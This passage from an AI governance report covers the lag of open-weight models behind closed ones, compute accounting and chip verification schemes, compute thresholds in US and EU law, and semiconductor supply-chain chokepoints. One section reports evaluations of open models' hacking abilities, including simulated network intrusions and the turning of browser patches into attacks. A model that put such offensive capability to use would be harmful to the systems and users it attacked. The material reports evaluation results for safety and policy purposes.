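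Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open model on each day and finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule favors open models because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. Others use private tests or look only at hacking. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks chosen in advance. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's index to hacking, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

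| Evaluator | Open models tested | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
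| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 177 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 74% on a public coding benchmark, against 81% for GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a coding test that CAISI had never published. One would expect this pattern if a developer had tuned its model to the public tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that outside companies sometimes host open models badly, which would artificially lower their scores on private tests. The true lag is therefore probably closer to eight months than to three. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, which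 makes the lag longer still.

The lag is surprisingly short given the differences in compute. If everyone used the same methods and grew at the same pace, a follower's delay in years would be

lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

where R is how many times more compute the leader has and g is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute. With fivefold growth in training compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, g is 15. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by about ten months, and one with a hundredth by about twenty. A lag of four months corresponds to a leader with only 2.5 times as much compute, and one of eight months to about six times as much. The gap between Grok 4 and the Chinese models in the earlier table was far bigger than either. Distillation, good engineering, heavy use of computing time and tuning to benchmarks could each account for some of the difference, and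 so could leading developers' training some of their best models on much less compute than Grok 4. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributes.

An average lag can also hide a sudden jump at the frontier. AISI cautioned that its figure didn't predict whether open models would match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed. That July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined the strongest open model. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. Yet it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests. In 41 attempts at writing exploits, it wrote none that gave full control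 of the target, while the best models managed 20.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the better closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This puts the reply of Pilz and colleagues into practice, and it might work in hacking, because the same ability that finds a flaw helps to repair it. But repairs take time to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

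## Counting and detecting compute: from a researcher's statistic to a legal threshold

People who called compute quantifiable and detectable often conflated three abilities, though evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A developer can add up the operations in its own training run from records it already keeps. An outsider can notice a building that holds tens of thousands of chips. It is much harder for an outsider to find out what those chips computed, and researchers were still designing ways to do so in 2026.

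### Developers counting their own compute

In 2018 OpenAI could estimate other developers' training compute only because those developers had published the details of their runs. OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever its precision, and acknowledged that this made "FLOP" a slight misnomer. An operation on 8-bit numbers needs far less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, so two runs with the same count can need very different amounts of equipment.

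Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, looked for ways to let outsiders check what AI developers say about their work. Many papers reported the compute behind a result, but there was no standard for reporting it, so even developers who wanted to be open couldn't give comparable figures. Compute was hard to count consistently because developers mixed levels of precision within a run, combined several kinds of processor, and often started from a model that someone else had already trained. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one laboratory account for a single project's compute in great detail and report whether others could do the same. They did not want to require this of everyone, because the accounting would cost money and it was unclear who should see the results.

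They did suggest one use beyond bookkeeping. An auditor who knows how much computing power a company has can compare it with what the company reported using for a project, and ask about the difference. This is a sensible check, but a large difference would not prove much, because companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments.

Brundage and colleagues also wanted AI chips to have the security features that ordinary processors already had. One is the secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that protects a program even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. Another is remote attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running, so that a distant party can trust it. In one test, training inside an enclave on an ordinary processor took about 5% longer. The aim in 2020 was mostly to protect data and models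 from theft, but inspectors could use the same features.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, thought the lack of a standard counting method was not critical, because the compute in large runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of a factor of two equals about six months of growth. That is acceptable for estimating a trend, but under a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, it could decide whether a company is covered if its run comes to 0.7 × 10^26 by one method and 1.4 × 10^26 by another.

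### How many chips a large run needs

The hardware behind a training run follows from a short calculation. Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for large runs in 2023, does about 10^15 operations per second at the precision used for training. If it achieves 35% of that speed over 90 days, it completes:

10^15 × 0.35 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 37,000 chips for three months. Sastry and colleagues give the power draw of a server with eight of these chips as 10.2 kilowatts, which puts the whole cluster at about 47 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. The same calculation for other sizes of run gives:

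| Run | Operations | Chips for 90 days | Power for servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 115 | 0.15 MW |
| Lowest threshold in one set of treaty proposals | 10^24 | 370 | 0.5 MW |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 3,700 | 5 MW |
| US threshold of 2023 | 10^26 | 37,000 | 47 MW |
| Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10^26 | 184,000 | 234 MW |

The largest runs are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues describe data centers the size of several football fields that cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and an allocation of electricity. Some data centers are underground, and an owner might conceal one inside another industrial site, but as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. But finding the building is only a first step, because about 140 data centers with more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023, and a run of 10^26 operations would fit in half of any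 one of them.

At the other end of the table, a run the size of GPT-3 needs fifteen servers, which a university or a mid-sized company could own for many reasons. Satellite images and electricity bills would not single them out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists the treaty threshold of 10^24 shown in the table and attributes it to Robert Trager and others. A country that signed a treaty with that threshold would have to be confident that no other party had a secret cluster drawing half a megawatt.

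A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. If it is willing to wait a year for its 10^26 operations, it needs only about 9,000 chips and 12 megawatts. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold for clusters of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed. The 37,000-chip cluster would have fallen well below that threshold, although a model trained there would have crossed the order's 10^26-operation threshold in three months. The government would have learned of that run only from the developer's report.

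Spreading training over several sites makes detection even harder. A run of 10^26 operations divided among ten data centers would draw less than 5 megawatts at each. The main obstacle to dividing a run is communication, because chips in training constantly exchange large amounts of data, and links between buildings are much slower than links within one. Slow communication also makes gaming cards poor substitutes for data-center chips. An H100 exchanges data with other chips at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for a high-end gaming card of the same period.

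These limits make it expensive, but not impossible, to spread training across sites. They matter only for detection that relies on buildings and power, because someone who knows where the individual chips are can still find the run, however many sites it uses.

### Shavit's scheme for checking what chips did

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors might establish what a set of chips had computed. The model was nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges produce fuel for reactors and material for bombs, and international inspectors check which of the two a country is making. Similarly, the same chips can train a harmless model or a forbidden one. The scheme would work as follows:

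1. A group of governments registers each AI chip when it leaves the factory and keeps a directory of the owners.
2. Software built into the chip interrupts its work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights then in its memory. It saves a hash of the copy, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. Random timing stops an owner from swapping in innocent weights just before a scheduled copy.
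3. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of every run, with the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights from various points along the way. Inspectors receive only hashes of these files.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering, and read the saved hashes.
5. For every hash they find, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. On a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, a program repeats a few short stretches of the training and compares the results. Other programs then test the transcript against the rules, so the inspectors never see the data.

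A developer who refuses to produce a transcript draws suspicion, as a company does when it refuses an audit.

Shavit also calculated how many chips the inspectors would have to examine. Suppose they want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, and each chip saves a copy about once every ten days. A chip that worked on the run for a month then has a 95% chance of holding at least one copy. As long as the run uses a small share of all chips, the formula simplifies to:

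inspections per month ≈ 2.3 × all chips / (chips in the run × 0.95)

The 2.3 comes from the 90% target (−ln 0.1). If the world has ten million AI chips, a run the size of GPT-3 would occupy about 121 of them for a month at full speed, and inspectors would need 2.4 million inspections a year to catch it. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would occupy about 49,000 chips and need only 6,000 inspections a year. For runs of about 10^25 operations, on chips three times as fast as the H100, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year, which would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

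These figures guarantee detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. A copy of the model saved before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Inspectors can compensate by aiming at half the limit and doing twice the work.

Falling compute requirements are a bigger problem. Smaller forbidden runs take more inspections to catch, so if the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold a year, catching it after three years takes 27 times as many inspections. Shavit's 6,000 a year would become about 160,000, even if no more chips were made. Shavit acknowledged that the number would rise, but suggested that the most worrying runs might be those near the frontier, which would stay easy to find.

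The scheme also depends on parts nobody had built. Researchers had already found ways to fake the kind of transcript it needs, and Shavit left a reliable method to future work. AI chips also do other jobs, such as climate modeling, and nobody had a simple way to tell which job a chip was doing. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features.

Shavit suggested that developers commit to their training data in advance, which would make a fake transcript harder to prepare. But Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the idea to reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training. This difficulty has grown since 2023, as developers have turned more to reinforcement learning.

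### Verification research in 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals rely less on trusting the chip itself. Shavit noted that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, which is why his scheme needs physical inspections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that flows in and out of a cluster. Inspectors would still have to analyze this raw record to learn how the owner used the cluster. The proposal covers only clusters that the owner has declared.

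*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is similarly limited in scope. It describes an agreement under which inspectors ensure that declared chips do permitted work, such as running existing models, and not large-scale training. The system needs the owner's cooperation and works only as well as it covers the world's chips, and the paper leaves the question of coverage to others. It still makes a good case for inspecting declared clusters, because they hold most of the computing power and someone trying to break the rules would want to use them. Hidden chips remain the harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers how to track chips and enforce limits on them, but it leaves out consumer graphics cards and assesses only technical feasibility, not whether governments or companies would accept the measures.

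It is much easier to check where a chip is than what it does. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes measuring how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server whose location is known. A signal in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a four-millisecond round trip must be within roughly 400 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay an answer but can't speed it up beyond this limit. The chip signs its answer with a unique key so that another chip can't answer in its place. Manufacturers could add the function to existing chips through a software update. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores another way to identify individual chips.

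*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* accordingly treats software-based location checks as a near-term option and rates on-chip metering, in which a chip records how much it computes, as far from ready. American legislators have also concentrated on location. The Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Location verification would help a government find smuggled chips, but it would not show whether a chip was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

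### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers adopted compute thresholds without waiting for any of this. The laws rely on developers to count and report their own compute, which is the part of the argument best supported by evidence.

The executive order of October 2023, the first of the American rules, required developers above its threshold to notify the government, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. No general federal rule has replaced it, and states have passed their own rules.

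| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notify the government; report security measures and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework; protect whistleblowers; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
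| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical incidents, generally within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

California had first tried a stricter law, SB 1047, which would initially have covered models above the same 10^26 threshold. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois has passed a law that also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these requirements limits how much compute a developer may use.

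New York's law uses both compute and revenue thresholds. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations has some duties, but the heavier ones, including registration with the state, apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. New York opened its registration portal before the law took effect, and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce it in November 2026. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small amounts for companies of that size.

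The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can put a model below that threshold in the same category on other grounds. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that would have used training compute as one of several criteria for identifying "critical AI".

### Hooker's objections and the reply

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known attack on these rules in July 2024. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. It calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's version for policymakers,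 *The Limits of Thresholds*, recommends thresholds that change over time, other ways of choosing which models to examine, and clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere develops language models and so has a stake in how governments regulate them, but the technical points do not depend on that interest.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for, though they accepted much of its factual case. They argued that compute correlates with a model's loss, loss with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but because each link is imperfect they called compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They wanted regulators to use it only as an "initial filter" to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of a model's capabilities should then determine what precautions the developer must take. They pointed out that EU law already treats online platforms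 this way, imposing extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU without assuming that each one is harmful.

Their case for using compute as the filter is mostly practical. A developer can estimate the compute with little effort before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the amount of use without seeing the customer's data or code. Developers can lower a benchmark score on purpose to avoid regulation, but using less compute with the same methods gives them a worse model. A threshold also spares small firms, because few of them can pay for a run that large. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming a rental price they considered rather optimistic.

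Hooker and her critics therefore disagree less about compute than about how much a filter has to catch. A filter can flag some harmless models if the extra duties are light, as the American ones mostly are, but it must not miss many dangerous ones. By that standard, thresholds looked better in 2024 than they do now. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still current, defended them by arguing that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. If the reports and Epoch AI's estimates are right, GPT-5 was below the American threshold, and Kimi K2.5, the open model that roughly matched Grok 4, was below both the American and European thresholds.

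These estimates are uncertain, and a regulator can sensibly ignore a weaker model. But Kimi K2.5 was not weak by the standards of the year before, and anyone could download it. The filter is still useful because it identifies most of the large companies that build frontier models, and a regulator who knows the company can ask about its other models. A list of companies with very many chips would do this nearly as well.

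Another objection is that thresholds encourage developers to use less compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that they add to the pressure for efficiency already on small firms, universities and Chinese companies short of chips. The incentive is real but probably small. Cutting the cost of a $70 million training run by a tenth saves $7 million, which is a much stronger reason to be efficient than avoiding a transparency report. A threshold that triggered expensive duties would create a stronger incentive.

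### What the count leaves out

Lawmakers also have to define which operations count as training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because the later steps use little compute and developers repeat them often. In the large models they knew of, those steps usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most 14%. A recital to the EU's AI Act instead includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total. New York also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes.

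The spread of reinforcement learning has made New York's definition the better one. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would cross the threshold in New York but not under Heim and Koessler's rule. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into having the model attempt problems, which is the same kind of work as answering a customer. A company counting its training compute therefore needs to know why a chip was running as well as for how long.

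Counting all the compute used to develop a model still does not capture improvements that take little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A technique that adds only 1% to the total can therefore make a model much more capable without pushing it over the threshold. Heim and Koessler would rely on tests of the finished model to detect such gains.

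*Beyond Training* finds that neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one covers inference, the compute used when a model answers questions, and that the AI Act's exceptions for models used inside a company widen this gap. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* explains that adding inference to the total would not work well because the amount depends on how each user runs the model. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord suggests that regulators might keep the 10^26 threshold for pre-training and add a second, lower one.

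The existing thresholds will need revision in any case. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, with the number added each year growing. A fixed threshold catches more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, while better methods let capable models stay below it. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, and lowering it would do the reverse.

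Legislators expected the thresholds to change. The AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office revise its threshold, and the executive order gave that job to the Commerce Secretary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26. That would match the American laws and save regulators a good deal of work, but by the estimates above it would also exempt GPT-5.

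## Where the chip supply chain is concentrated: the think-tank studies of 2019–2021

A compute threshold works only on developers that a government can regulate. The US government cannot make a laboratory in Beijing file a report, but it may be able to influence which chips that laboratory can buy, because the makers of the best chips depend on a few suppliers in the United States and allied countries. Saif Khan and two coauthors at CSET traced these dependencies in four main studies between December 2019 and January 2021. Khan wrote or co-wrote all four, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

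### What counts as a chokepoint

The CSET studies call a dependency of this kind a chokepoint. A step in a supply chain is a chokepoint for a particular buyer if it meets four conditions:

1. The buyer cannot make the product without it.
2. Very few companies supply it.
3. The buyer would need years to replace it, whether by building its own or by finding another way to make the product.
4. The suppliers are in countries that are willing to cut the buyer off.

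In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), Khan, Mann and Peterson defined a chokepoint more briefly, as an item necessary for advanced chip production that only the United States and its allies make. In an endnote they listed what makes a chokepoint robust. It should be an expensive physical item that is hard to steal or copy, and making it should take know-how that people can't get from a manual. It should also have few suppliers, preferably because the cost of entering the business keeps others out. Most of these criteria concern the third condition, how long a buyer would need to find a way around the chokepoint.

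Market share is a poor guide to a country's ability to make a tool. In 2019 one American company sold all the machines that mark silicon wafers (the discs on which fabs build chips) with identifying codes. But the whole market was worth about $500,000, and Khan and colleagues thought other countries could easily build such machines. Chinese companies had only a few percent of the market for dry etching tools, which carve patterns into a chip with gases, but one of them, AMEC, was good enough to supply TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm production lines. The United States had dropped such tools from its control list in 2016.

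China produced 95.7% of the world's low-grade gallium, a metal used in some military and space chips. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) rated the danger of this dependence as only moderate, since producers elsewhere were probably holding back output and could expand it. China restricted gallium exports in 2023, which raised prices but did not stop chip production. Rare earths are a more serious case. China's share of mining fell from 97% to 71% after it briefly cut exports in 2010, but it still processed nearly all the world's mined rare earths.

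Huawei's experience shows the difference between having a large market share and controlling a chokepoint. In May 2019 the US government barred American companies from selling to Huawei without a license. Leading American chip companies lost a median of 4 to 9% of their revenue, while Huawei began buying from suppliers in other countries. In 2020 the Commerce Department stopped foreign fabs, including TSMC, from using American equipment to make chips for Huawei. This rule was much harder to get around, because advanced fabs couldn't do without the equipment.

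### The theory behind it

In an endnote, Khan's December 2019 brief cites two works of political science for its theory. One is Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's "Weaponized Interdependence", published that summer in International Security. The article argues that companies build global networks for efficiency, and that these networks tend to develop a few hubs that most of the traffic passes through. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). The article's main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system for bank payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure.

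A fab that can no longer buy machines keeps the ones it has, whereas a bank disconnected from SWIFT loses the service at once. Khan thought the machines might take years to wear out, and only if foreign engineers also stopped repairing them. Photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that Khan compared to printer ink cartridges, would run out much faster because a fab uses them up continually.

In "The Logic of Strategic Assets", Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, the founder of GovAI, argued that to deserve a government's attention at the highest level, a good must be important and private buyers and sellers must fail to account for some of its value or risk. One such failure involves dependence on foreign suppliers. A phone company that buys foreign chips considers their price and quality, but it has little reason to consider what would happen to the whole country if foreigners stopped selling.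 Ding and Dafoe thought this risk was greatest when there are few foreign suppliers, the country needs a steady flow of the good, and higher prices neither reduce demand much nor bring in new suppliers quickly. Khan called AI chips an archetypal case.

The CSET studies focused more on denial than on the panopticon effect, but the panopticon effect is at least as useful for governing AI. A scheme like Shavit's, in which governments register each AI chip as it leaves the factory, would be far easier to run with one or two factories than with fifty.

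### The steps and their shares

Khan and colleagues estimated how much each step contributes to the value of the world's chips, and how the companies of each country or region shared the market. The figures are mostly for 2019:

| Step | Share of total value | US | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 19% | 10% | 6% | 10% | 5% |
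| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | <1% | 3% | 0% | 0% | <1% |
| Licensed design components | 0.9% | 52% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 43% | 2% |
| Fab equipment | 14.9% | 44% | 2% | 29% | <1% | 23% | 1% |
| Silicon wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 10% | 56% | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 22% | 10% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Packaging and testing | 9.6% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 29% | 5% | 14% |
| Packaging and testing equipment | 2.4% | 23% | 9% | 44% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
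| All steps | 100% | 39% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 11% | 6% |

The United States and its allies had 92% of the total. The table assigns each company to the country of its headquarters, so American companies have a third of fabrication even though only about 10% of the world's fab capacity was on American soil. It also covers every kind of chip, including those in cars and washing machines. Khan estimated in April 2020 that only 8.5% of the world's fab capacity could make state-of-the-art AI chips, which Khan defined as chips at 16 nm or below. A step's share of the value also doesn't show how much depends on it, since design software is only 1.5% of the total but is needed to make any modern chip.

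American companies led in design, especially of the chips that AI developers use most. Nvidia had 73% of the market for stand-alone GPUs and AMD had the rest. The only significant Chinese GPU company, Jingjia Micro, sold $36 million worth of 28 nm GPUs in 2019. Khan and colleagues still thought AI chip design was within China's reach. A chip that does only AI calculations is easier to design than a general-purpose processor, because engineers can optimize it for a narrow range of work. Huawei had already designed one, the Ascend 910, that could compete with the leading chips in training. But TSMC made it, and it contained parts that Huawei licensed from the British company Arm.

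Engineers drew chips by hand until the 1970s, but chips now have billions of transistors and engineers need software to design them. By Khan's figures, four American companies had 90% of the market for this software: Synopsys (37%), Cadence (25%), Mentor Graphics (15%, and by then under German ownership) and Ansys (13%). Each manufacturing process limits what a designer can do, and the leaders keep their position partly because Intel, Samsung and TSMC show them the details of a new process while still developing it. A Chinese competitor gets those details later or only in part. China's whole design software industry had about 300 engineers, compared with more than 5,000 at Synopsys.

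Software is easier to copy than a machine, though, so it fails the CSET group's first test of robustness. Open designs such as RISC-V, which anyone can use for free, also gave China a possible alternative to Arm, whose designs were in 95% of Chinese chips. Khan and colleagues thought that building on the open designs could take years.

### Equipment, and lithography above all

Making a chip takes dozens of kinds of machine, and Khan and colleagues called this equipment the most severe chokepoint in China's supply chain. Six companies dominated the equipment market. The table shows their market shares, as reported in two of Khan's briefs, and the portion of their revenue that came from China, as reported in the later brief.

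| Company | Country | Market share, December 2019 brief | Market share, January 2021 brief | Revenue from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | US | 18.8% | 18% | 29% |
| ASML | Netherlands | 17.6% | 17% | 15% |
| Lam Research | US | 16.8% | 12% | 16% |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 16.7% | 12% | 18% |
| KLA | US | 6.4% | 6% | 16% |
| Nikon | Japan | about 2% | 2% | 28% |

The combined share drops from 78% to 67% between the briefs. The market can hardly have changed that much in a year, so the two sources probably define equipment differently. In either case, no single company or country controls equipment as a whole, though some control particular kinds of machine. Khan's first brief named lithography as the main chokepoint, with deposition, etching and inspection tools as secondary ones.

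The most advanced DUV lithography tools use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and shine it through water to sharpen the image, so they are called immersion tools. EUV tools use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, which can print much finer lines. ASML was the only maker of EUV tools and had one competitor in immersion tools, Nikon. In 2019 the EUV market was worth $3.1 billion and the immersion market $5.8 billion.

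Khan and colleagues also considered whether a buyer who can't get these tools could print small patterns another way. A beam of electrons can draw lines as fine as the best lithography tools can print. But it draws them one at a time, while a scanner projects a whole pattern through a mask, so it is far too slow for mass production. Fabs use it mainly to make the masks. Imprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the wafer with a template, is fast enough in theory but produced too many defects. This is good evidence for the first condition when a buyer needs chips in large numbers. It is much weaker when a buyer needs only a few hundred chips for a weapon, which is why Khan wanted controls on electron-beam tools too.

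The third condition depends on how hard the machine is to build. An EUV tool costs more than $100 million and has about 100,000 parts. ASML sold its first in 2010 and, by Khan's account, needed another decade and help from customers to make the technology viable for mass production. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all invested in the company to support its research. Since ASML took that long with its customers' money and engineers, a newcomer without them will probably take longer. The CSET group expected China to need at least ten years.

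ASML gets its light sources from Cymer, its American subsidiary, and its mirrors and lasers from two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf. Khan pointed out that the United States or Germany could therefore restrict EUV tools through their components even if the Dutch government refused to. EUV and immersion tools also need a companion machine that coats the wafer with photoresist and develops the pattern, and only Japanese companies made the most advanced of these machines.

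### Materials, fabs and packaging

Japanese companies supplied 90% of the world's photoresists and more than half of its silicon wafers. Japan also provided the clearest example of a government using a chip chokepoint against another country. In July 2019, during a political dispute, it restricted exports of photoresists and two other chemicals to South Korea, which put Samsung's fabs in jeopardy. Japan withdrew part of the restrictions that December. The episode supports the claim that materials can give quick leverage. It also shows that a country can use this leverage against a friendly one, since Japan and South Korea are both American allies.

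Fabrication had become concentrated because each new node costs much more than the last, and only a few companies can sell enough chips to cover the cost. GlobalFoundries, the top operator of contract fabs in the United States, stopped developing nodes smaller than 12 nm in 2018. By 2020 TSMC, Samsung and Intel had virtually all the capacity for processors at 10 nm or below, and only TSMC and Samsung had reached 5 nm. TSMC had 54% of all contract manufacturing of processors and a larger share at the leading edge. Intel made mostly its own designs, so Nvidia and AMD had no advanced contract manufacturer in the United States.

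Packaging and testing take a lot of labor and had the lowest barriers to entry. Companies had moved the work to poorer countries, and 22% of the world's packaging plants were in China. Here it was the United States that depended on other countries, and Khan and colleagues called this arguably a weak point. They also noted that packaging was starting to limit performance, because the number of transistors was growing much faster than the number of connections between processors and memory.

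### What a cutoff would cost each side

Older chips can still do arithmetic, so the value of a chokepoint depends on how much worse the alternatives are. Khan and Mann built a cost model to measure the difference. CSET calculated that a wafer cost about $16,988 when processed at 5 nm and about $9,346 at 7 nm. A chip with the same number of transistors takes up nearly twice as much silicon at 7 nm, so a wafer yields about 71 chips at 5 nm and 40 at 7 nm. The cost per chip is therefore almost the same, at $238 for 5 nm and $233 for 7 nm. eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs* lists a further $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing, which brings the total for the 5 nm chip to $426.

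New nodes hardly reduce the price of making a transistor, then, and most of their advantage comes from using less electricity. Khan later used the model to compare possible cutoffs, and estimated what each would cost the equipment companies that lost their Chinese customers:

| China loses tools for | Cost of using the chips it could still make, compared with 5 nm | Suppliers' lost gross margin over two years |
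|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $0.9 billion |
| 5 nm and below | less than 2 times | minimal |

The cost multiples are large in the top rows and surprisingly small at the bottom. A training run that costs $70 million on 5 nm chips would cost $350 million at five times the price, which a large company or a government can pay, and $1.75 billion at 25 times. The last row fits the argument poorly. EUV tools meet the definition of a chokepoint better than anything else in the supply chain, but a country without them would have paid less than double. Khan recognized this and described a cutoff at 5 nm as a fallback. The penalty for lacking EUV has since grown, as the leading fabs have moved to smaller nodes that depend on it.

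Khan based the estimate of the suppliers' losses on the $13.2 billion expected to be spent on fab equipment in China in 2021. Companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold 94% of that equipment, with a gross margin of about 45%, so a complete ban would cost them about $5.6 billion a year. Khan counted two years of losses, or $11.2 billion, and scaled the figure down for each narrower cutoff.

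The estimate depends heavily on the two-year limit. Khan reasoned, using Ding and Dafoe's point about demand, that the world would want the same number of chips wherever companies made them, so if China built fewer fabs, other countries would build more and buy the machines instead. But Khan and colleagues also reported that many Chinese fabs stayed open only with state support and made few working chips. Other countries might not replace those fabs, so some of the sales might never come back.

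### Leverage or resilience

When a supply chain is concentrated enough to give one country power over another, it also leaves everyone exposed to an earthquake, fire or war in one of the places it depends on. Studies with different aims from CSET's described much the same concentration and focused mostly on this risk.

The industry had long defended the global division of labor. *Beyond Borders* (2016), from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, argued that a country trying to build the whole chain at home would weaken its own chip industry. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), from the association and Boston Consulting Group, counted more than fifty points in the supply chain where one region had over 65% of the world market, and treated each as a possible point of failure. It estimated that full self-sufficiency for every region would have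 cost at least $1 trillion up front and raised chip prices by 35 to 65%. It recommended targeted incentives for new fabs and open trade for the rest.

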